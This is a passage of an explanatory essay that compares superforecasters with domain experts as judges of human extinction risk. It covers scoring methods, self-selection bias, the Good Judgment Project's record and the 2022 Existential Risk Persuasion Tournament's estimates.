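# Generalist superforecasters as a comparison group for domain experts on extinction risk

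## Why compare generalist forecasters with experts on extinction risk?

Estimates of extinction risk are probabilities that people assign to humanity dying out by some date, often 2100, whether through nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, artificial intelligence (AI) or another cause. Most published estimates come from people who chose to work on these dangers. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has also put the same questions to superforecasters, people whom a forecasting tournament has ranked among its most accurate participants. They are called generalists because FRI recruits them for forecasting skill, not for knowledge of any particular risk. The first large comparison of the two groups was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which the experts were more worried than the superforecasters.

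Experts also disagree widely with one another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. When estimates vary this much, a survey's result can depend heavily on which experts it reaches.

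### What the forecasts are about

Part of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and research director at FRI, recalls that the XPT's organisers spent about six months on definitions. The older literature on AI risk used wordings that ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone.

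The XPT defined two outcomes. *Extinction* means that humanity dies out or that the world population falls below 5,000. *Catastrophe* means that at least 10% of the world's population, today more than 800 million people, dies within five years. A war that killed nine people in ten would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader term, which philosophers such as Toby Ord use for any permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. People often use the three terms loosely. Karger, for example, puts both XPT outcomes under "existential catastrophe" in the interview. Yampolskiy's 99% is not directly comparable with anyone's figure for extinction.

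A *probability forecast* gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen, where the event is defined precisely enough that someone can later tell whether it did. To summarise a group's forecasts, researchers usually report the *median*, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%, while the average is about 13%, mostly because of the one person who answered 60%.

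The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions because a single good score may be luck. Some papers double the score, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

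Forecasters commonly start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, illustrates both with car insurance. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, then perhaps narrows the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. There is never one correct class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so.

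### Why nobody can check an extinction estimate

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the superforecasters, made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see whether it came true. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" for predictions of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred, and most of the forecasters will be dead by 2100 even if it does not.

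Even waiting until 2100 to score extinction forecasts would reveal little about who forecast better. Suppose that one forecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 5% and another at 0.5%, and that humanity survives. Their Brier scores would be 0.0025 and 0.000025. The difference is about a twentieth of what separates a forecast of 0.8 from one of 0.7 on an ordinary event that happens (0.04 against 0.09), so one middling question about an election would outweigh it. Scoring also favors low forecasts, because it can take place only if people survive, and then the lower number always scores better, however large the danger was. Karger makes the related point that if forecasters disagree about events with a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none of the events will happen, and nobody will find out who was right.

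A good record on other questions is limited evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would change their minds about aliens, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction through AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They make an exception for asteroids, because scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. No comparable physical relationship links small AI accidents to human extinction.

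In most fields the forecaster's character hardly matters, because outcomes eventually reveal any bias. A few elections would show that a group of election forecasters leaned towards incumbents. Extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way, so any bias people bring to the question stays in their answers. Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Because these estimates can't be tested, it is important to know how the people who give them came to do so.

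### Who enters, who stays and who answers

*Self-selection* occurs when people who already hold a view are more likely to enter a field or volunteer for a study. It can happen at three points.

Selection begins with who enters the field. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity has a strong reason to make a career of preventing it, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will probably study something else. Similarly, if believers are more likely than others to study philosophy of religion, a majority of believers among its specialists is weak evidence for God.

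AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, examined this selection effect for a related question, when AI will match humans. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes a person's view partly to what they know about AI and partly to traits they had before learning about it, such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about progress are more likely to join the field, so its members will expect faster progress than "random people who became well informed" would. In the data AI Impacts used, people working on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) gave dates around two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would greater knowledge among the specialists, and AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out.

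Staying in a field can reinforce the first effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers constantly hear that their technology will change the world, and that in the smaller AI safety community a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment to the cause. Researchers who come to think the danger is small have less reason to stay. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects that selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on, because many clever people look for ways AI could cause disaster and few have a motive to look as hard for reasons it wouldn't. Sempere still regards the risk as important but objects to treating it as nearly certain. These claims rest on observation of the community rather than records of what people believed before they joined and after they left, and this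 is the least documented of the three steps.

Experts also choose whether to answer a survey. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gathered predictions from 2,778 people in October 2023, roughly 15% of those invited. Critics suspected that the sample leaned towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The survey team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question also reached the last page, so few could have quit over the questions on extinction. But neither check shows what researchers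 who never opened the invitation think.

Selection at this last step can also lower the estimates. The XPT asked for about 50 hours of work. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have declined because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risk rather than estimating it, which would leave the participants less worried than their field. Karger gives this little weight because the XPT experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. But earlier surveys might have missed the same busy people, so the resemblance is only modestly reassuring. Who enters the field and who stays in it probably push estimates of extinction risk up, while who answers could push them either way, so nobody can determine the net effect from the experts' estimates alone.

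### What a second group adds, and what it assumes

If 60 out of 100 patients in a drug trial recover, researchers cannot tell how much the drug helped without knowing how many would have recovered anyway. They therefore also follow a *comparison group* of similar patients who do not get the drug. If 55 out of 100 recover in that group, most of the 60 would probably have recovered without the drug. Researchers usually choose at random who gets the drug, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

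People are not randomly assigned to become scholars of nuclear war. Generalists and experts differ in training, habits of thought and the people they spend their days with, as well as in whether they sought out the subject. Using the comparison to estimate the effect of selection therefore requires assuming that *without selection, experts and generalists would have given about the same estimates*.

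A little notation makes it easier to see how much hangs on this. Let E be the experts' median estimate and G the generalists'. Let E\* be the estimate experts would give if the field had drawn its members at random from capable people and then trained them, which is the imaginary group of random but well-informed people in the AI Impacts argument. Then

E − G = (E − E\*) + (E\* − G)

The study measures the gap on the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the effect of self-selection. The second term covers everything else: what training teaches, what specialists get wrong because of their training, and any leanings of the generalists' own. The gap equals the effect of selection only if E\* = G.

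Suppose that experts put the risk of extinction at 10% and generalists put it at 2%. These two figures aren't enough to tell how much of the 8-point gap comes from selection, meaning which experts took part. If randomly drawn experts would have said 2%, selection accounts for the whole gap. If they would have said 7%, selection accounts for 3 points, and the other 5 may reflect real knowledge that the generalists lack. If the most worried experts stayed away and randomly drawn experts would have said 12%, selection *lowered* the experts' figure and narrowed the gap by 2 points.

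For its own question, AI Impacts treated the gap between groups as a rough upper limit on selection bias, because the other likely causes push in the same direction and selection can therefore explain at most the whole gap. This is a reasonable use of the comparison, and it claims less than treating the gap as a measurement of selection bias. But the limit fails if training makes people less worried. If randomly drawn experts had said 1% in the example, selection would account for 9 points, more than the entire gap. The comparison also doesn't show that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Karger specifically warns against that inference, since both estimates may be too high or both too low.

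### The case for generalists in the 2022 design paper

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) made the argument for bringing superforecasters into this field in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the XPT began. They begin with the problem of feedback. Forecasting tournaments work well on questions that resolve soon, but the questions that matter most for extinction may take decades. They list ten challenges in running a tournament on such risks, including whom to recruit. They describe a dispute between defenders of the traditional hierarchy of expertise and challengers who prefer generalists with strong predictive records, and propose to settle it by experiment. Some teams would consist of the people with the best track records among those with enough domain knowledge, and others of the people with the most domain knowledge among those who forecast well enough.

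The three authors expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists, and specialists to be better at identifying early warning signs, the short-run events that would show which way a long-run risk was heading. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat both. Their doubts about specialists drew on Tetlock's earlier research, in which accuracy fell fastest among experts who fit events to a single big theory and were making five-year forecasts in their own specialty. Tetlock's explanation was that slow feedback emboldens people to follow their theories, and feedback on extinction forecasts is as slow as it can be.

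The paper also proposes using superforecasters for *reciprocal scoring*, which gets around the missing outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast, so results arrive within days. The method fails if a team expects the other to be biased, because it can then score well by imitating the bias. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who dismisses the other team as "crazy China hawks" and mirrors them. Each team therefore has to believe that the other is trying to get the answer right and has a reputation to protect, and superforecasters fit that description.

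Both reasons concern accuracy. Karger and colleagues do not propose using generalists to correct for self-selection among experts, and one of their predictions makes generalists harder to use that way. They expected specialists to raise more false alarms about events that fit their theories, and to be slower to notice when events departed from those theories. Training could produce these habits in anyone who received it, in which case experts and generalists would differ even if the experts had been chosen at random.

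## How are superforecasters identified, and what does their record cover?

Superforecasters got their name in a forecasting tournament that the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2015. Critics had blamed intelligence analysts for missing the signs of the September 11 attacks and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2011 report for the National Academy of Sciences urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the tournament as IARPA's response. Five university-based research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second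 year, according to *The Superforecasters*, an account of the project in the magazine Luckbox.

### How the tournament worked

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Participants competed on leader boards, but anyone who answered at least 25 questions was paid $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) in *Superforecasting*, the whole tournament involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well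 over a million predictions.

IARPA chose the questions, 199 of them in the first two years. They included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within a specified eight-week period, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device that winter. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. IARPA also tried to pick questions for which a reasonable probability estimate would fall between 10% and 90%, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for AI Impacts (Kokotajlo, 2019).

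The project used the doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, and all the scores below are on that scale. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Forecasters could change their forecasts as often as they liked while a question was open, and their score was an average over days, so being right early improved their score. Someone who always spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, while the average participant scored 0.30.

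### The top 2% and what happened to them next

In the first year the organisers randomly assigned participants to twelve conditions, which differed in the training people received and in whether they worked alone, in teams or in a market. At the end of the year the organisers put the five best performers from each condition, 60 people or about 2% of the pool, into five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, and the project repeated the selection every year.

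In the second year, the new teams beat everyone else by a wide margin. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
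| Ordinary teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In a question's first week, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in its last.

If luck had put these 60 people at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year (regression to the mean). Mellers and colleagues found no evidence of this in the group's results. However, some individuals did slip. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters. This implies that someone two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 better the next. The elite group avoided that drop, probably because its new surroundings improved its forecasts enough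 to offset it.

Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams. All 60 superforecasters were put on elite teams and none continued alone, so the results can't separate the talent that got them selected from the effects of having strong teammates and being called superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), a later paper on the same teams, calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

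### What accurate forecasters have in common

Mellers and colleagues also looked for the traits and habits behind accuracy in 743 forecasters who took part in both years. They left out the elite teams because their experience had been so different. Forecasting skill was fairly stable. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions to close were still, on average, more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years.

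Accuracy correlated most strongly with how often people updated their forecasts (0.49), followed by working in a team and spending longer on a question (0.30 each). Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22, so knowing the subject helped even in this tournament of generalists. The correlation was 0.17 for training in probability and only 0.10 for open-mindedness, as measured by a questionnaire. Accuracy had no significant relationship with whether participants saw themselves as drawing on many small ideas or one big one, although Tetlock had emphasized that difference in his earlier research on experts.

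Frequent updating may not be a reliable sign of skill, because someone who revises a forecast every week takes in news that others miss. When the researchers counted only each person's first forecast, the benefit of updating disappeared, though the other relationships held up. Updating was the habit that most distinguished good forecasters in the tournament, but it is little help to someone giving a single probability for human extinction by 2100, since weekly news won't steadily reveal the answer.

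The training taught the use of base rates, among other things. Forecasters who had taken it could tag their written explanations with the principles they had applied. Kokotajlo notes that only one principle, the use of comparison classes (also called reference classes), had a significant positive correlation with success.

Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project, sells superforecasters' forecasts and has published its own account of how they did after the tournament. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 of them with 14,179 users of the company's public website on 108 questions about elections, economics, COVID-19 and other world events, matching forecasts that the two groups had made on the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' average score, where lower is better, was 0.166, which was 36% lower than the public's 0.259. When Karvetski combined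 each group's forecasts into one, the difference shrank to 25%, because averaging cancels out many of the errors that ordinary forecasters make. The company has an interest in this result, but the result agrees with the tournament's. Superforecasters' advantage over the public on this sort of question is about as well established as anything in the field.

### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

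For extinction risk, though, the relevant comparison is with experts rather than the public. Much of the superforecasters' reputation rests on a more impressive claim, that they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The claim appeared in a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, which cited a participant in the project and said the top forecasters did "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". Karvetski was still repeating a version of it in 2021.

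These analysts used a prediction market on the government's classified network, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%, though this market used points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that it received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

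The figures usually cited for the 30% come from an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014, and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. Ignatius can't have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column came out. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, say they don't know what Ignatius saw, and acknowledge that the company's website had described the comparison imprecisely.

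The winning method was an algorithm that combined recent forecasts from a selection of the project's participants, mostly ordinary forecasters but also some superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and promising test results, then pushed the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts had only their market price, so the 34.7% difference reflects how the forecasts were combined as well as who made them. Goldstein's team also picked the algorithm afterwards as the best of about twenty, though several others did almost as well. When both sides used a market, the project's forecasters were ahead by about 10%, which was not statistically significant, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

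The 10% may understate how well superforecasters do, since they had no market of their own that year. Good Judgment ran one the following year, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it was about as accurate as the algorithm. If a superforecaster market had done as well a year earlier, it would have comfortably beaten the analysts' market. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on different years and different sets of questions, and nobody has compared superforecasters directly with the analysts.

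It also isn't clear that the analysts were acting as experts. Analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions ranged from elections to commodity prices. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, gives the example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa trying to predict the price of the ruble. Analysts could choose their questions, so they may have kept to what they knew, or treated the market as a break from work and tried something else. If many of them tried other subjects, the market was largely another crowd of intelligent generalists, though with security clearances.

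Analysts' written reports are closer to what experts ordinarily produce. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 41 of them with the same classified market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities implied. The market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is ...*, replied that the readers had first made their own forecasts. The accuracy of those forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, so the study may have measured how well the readers themselves could forecast.

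### The wider evidence on forecasters and experts

These corrections owe much to Arb, a research consultancy that searched for every study comparing skilled forecasters with experts. The resulting review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two names are forum usernames), gives 99% confidence that forecasters beat the public and 95% that they beat simple statistical models. It found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and many of those were weak. Some had too few experts to make a good combined forecast, and in others the experts had aims besides accuracy.

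Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered 217 questions about infectious disease, and the experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting project, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, which would make the forecasters' lead look smaller than it is. Two of Arb's staff, writing for IFP, tentatively conclude that top forecasters have a small advantage over experts in the subjects studied so far. They add that almost nothing is known about how top forecasters compare with top experts.

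Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. This is a fair complaint, but if few studies have tested superforecasters against experts, the belief that superforecasters outperform experts also has little support.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is another common source for that belief, because it reported that experts did no better than "dilettantes". One of Arb's reviewers found that the dilettantes were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own field. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The book is evidence that narrow specialisation adds little to a highly trained person's accuracy, and none of its participants were superforecasters.

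Superforecasters have led experts by only a few percent, in a handful of studies, which weakens one argument for using them as a comparison group. If they had reliably beaten experts by 30% in every study, a gap between the two groups on extinction would be some reason to think the experts wrong. The smaller lead gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate. Arb also thought it possible, with 40% confidence, that expertise helps more in technical fields such as machine learning, where forecasters need to understand a system before they can predict what it will do.

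### Short horizons and ordinary events

Most of the superforecasters' record concerns events less than a year away. Questions stayed open for an average of a little over three months in the tournament and 214 days in Karvetski's later set. The superforecasters' advantage lasts across that range. In the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In Karvetski's set, the superforecasters' average error at any point in the 300 days before a question closed was smaller than the public's a month before it closed.

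It would be a mistake to extend that pattern to 2100, because how the two groups compare at 300 days is little evidence of how they compare decades ahead, when errors might grow so large that skill hardly matters. Kokotajlo judges that political events are somewhat predictable up to about two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Kokotajlo adds in the same review that predictability depends on the subject, since information about tomorrow's weather stops being useful within days while information about the climate is useful for decades. Extinction risks could resemble either weather or climate in this respect.

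The record also contains few rare events, partly by design. A question with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90% is a good test of skill because both outcomes are plausible. But questions about extinction require forecasters to distinguish between probabilities such as 0.1% and 1%, which they may never have had to do, even if they are very good at telling 60% from 70%. Testing this ability would take an enormous number of questions. Among 100 unrelated events that each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be about a 37% chance that none happened, in which case forecasters who had said 0.1% every time would look better than those who had correctly said 1%.

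Karvetski offers a little evidence about very low probabilities. When members of the public gave an outcome almost no chance (0.4% on average), it happened 6.5% of the time. Superforecasters did not show this overconfidence, and across all their forecasts, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. However, these figures come from many thousands of forecasts on the same 108 questions, so they cover few separate unlikely events.

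Good forecasters can score badly when an unlikely event happens. One question in the tournament's first year asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a death, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues treat the death as an event that could easily not have happened, and the fact that it did happen does not show that a 20% forecast was wrong.

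Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more troubling case because the experts did anticipate it. US intelligence called the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high. According to IFP, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February 2022. On February 18, six days before the invasion began, they still gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Metaculus users are not superforecasters, and US intelligence had sources that they lacked, but the specialists still recognized the risk of a rare and very large event earlier.

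### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts concerned whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would move. The researchers chose these topics because both change slowly and seldom, which gave long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. According to *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, the forecasts came from the same project as Tetlock's 2005 book. The generalists can't have been superforecasters, because the tournament that created the label began more than a decade after they made their forecasts.

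Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures the difference using AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, a larger gap than at shorter horizons.

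This complicates the case that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock made for generalists in 2022. Their doubts about specialists rested partly on Tetlock's earlier research on experts, but the results on nuclear weapons, which come from the same research project, favor specialists on a subject close to one of the main extinction risks. However, the results cover only two topics, and the companion article suggests that many of the questions were easy and the participants unusually good. Even the generalists scored 0.89, which is high for forecasts 25 years ahead.

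AUC also measures only whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. A specialist who gave Pakistan a 40% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and Portugal 2% would get the same AUC by saying 4% and 0.2%. Experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about how large the probability of extinction is, and a good AUC is no evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are the right size.

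## What did the 2022 tournament find?

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the XPT. COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a much-quoted table of existential risk estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these were one person's forecasts, and that FRI wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers.

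### Who took part

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (some of FRI's forum posts swap the two figures). FRI recruited the superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc. Some had earned the title in the original Good Judgment Project, and the others were top performers in the company's later tournaments.

To find experts, FRI contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified them by their publications and work history, a third person settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. It ended up with 32 specialists in AI, 15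 in long-run risks to humanity generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

The experts varied widely in seniority. The AI specialists included well-published researchers from leading labs, whereas eight of the biorisk experts were graduate students, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. Williams counts 14 biorisk experts instead of 12, and warns that they do not represent biorisk experts in general because FRI recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

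### How the tournament worked

Participants first gave their probabilities without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged the teams so that the two groups could argue directly. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

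Every participant had to answer the main questions about the risk of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their answers. Each team also compiled a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast and arguments for any higher and lower figures it found plausible.

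FRI promised prizes for accuracy on the questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicted the forecasts of both superforecasters and experts. Karger and colleagues had instead proposed in their design paper that teams make these predictions. FRI also paid bonuses to participants who both predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations.

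Under these rules, no prize depended directly on a person's own estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. Someone could answer 20%, correctly predict that nearly everyone else would answer less, and still score well. The prizes rewarded accurate predictions of other people's answers, in the hope that people who predict these well also tend to judge the risk well.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

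### The estimates for 2100

The table gives each group's median. In the first two rows, "experts" means all the experts in the tournament. In the rows on AI, nuclear war and pathogens, it means only the specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
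| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 10 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 4 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 | about 0 |

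The AI figures come from about 30 specialists, but the figures on engineered pathogens come from only seven. FRI's funders worried that open discussion of such pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so FRI asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament. Half of the biorisk experts skipped the second survey.

The figures are also less exact than their decimal places suggest. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, and the forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the two figures differ by a factor of about two even though the same people gave the forecasts within the same few months.

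Karger considers the agreement in the last row one of the most interesting results. Before the tournament, Karger had thought that experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. But the two groups gave almost the same answer on asteroids, where millions of years of evidence give a usable base rate. They also nearly agreed on the chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 0.85%.

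Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of even the most active participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

### Ratios and percentage points

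In that announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points. For extinction, the gap is 2.6 points for AI and half a point for nuclear war. But the ratios are similar, with the experts' figure about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. The largest ratio is for engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters', though the gap is only 1 percentage point.

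Whether the two groups differ more on catastrophe or extinction also depends on how the gap is measured. For all causes together, their forecasts are 11 percentage points apart on catastrophe and 5 on extinction, but the ratio between them is six to one on extinction and a little over two to one on catastrophe.

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts also depends on the deadline. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For 2030, superforecasters said 0.0001% and AI experts 0.02%, a ratio of 200 to 1. For 2050 the figures were 0.03% and 1.1%, or 37 to 1, and for 2100 the ratio was 8 to 1. Over the same dates the difference grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points, so it would be accurate to report either that the groups converge in the long run or that they diverge.

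Whether to compare the estimates by percentage points or by ratio depends on the decision. Percentage points suit the question of whether humanity will probably survive the century, and there the groups aren't far apart, since superforecasters give a 99% chance of survival and experts 94%. The ratio is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. With eight billion people alive, a program that removed a tenth of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens would save 80,000 lives on average if the superforecasters are right and 8 million if the experts are, so a budget that looks generous on the first estimate would be far too small on the second.

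FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, although their probabilities of extinction from AI differed eightfold. Superforecasters did so despite thinking a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). They put nuclear war first only in a survey after the tournament, which asked how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet working on any of these risks.

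### Would a catastrophe kill everyone?

Extinction would almost always involve a catastrophe, so dividing a group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives an estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to leave almost nobody alive. The estimate is rough because a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view.

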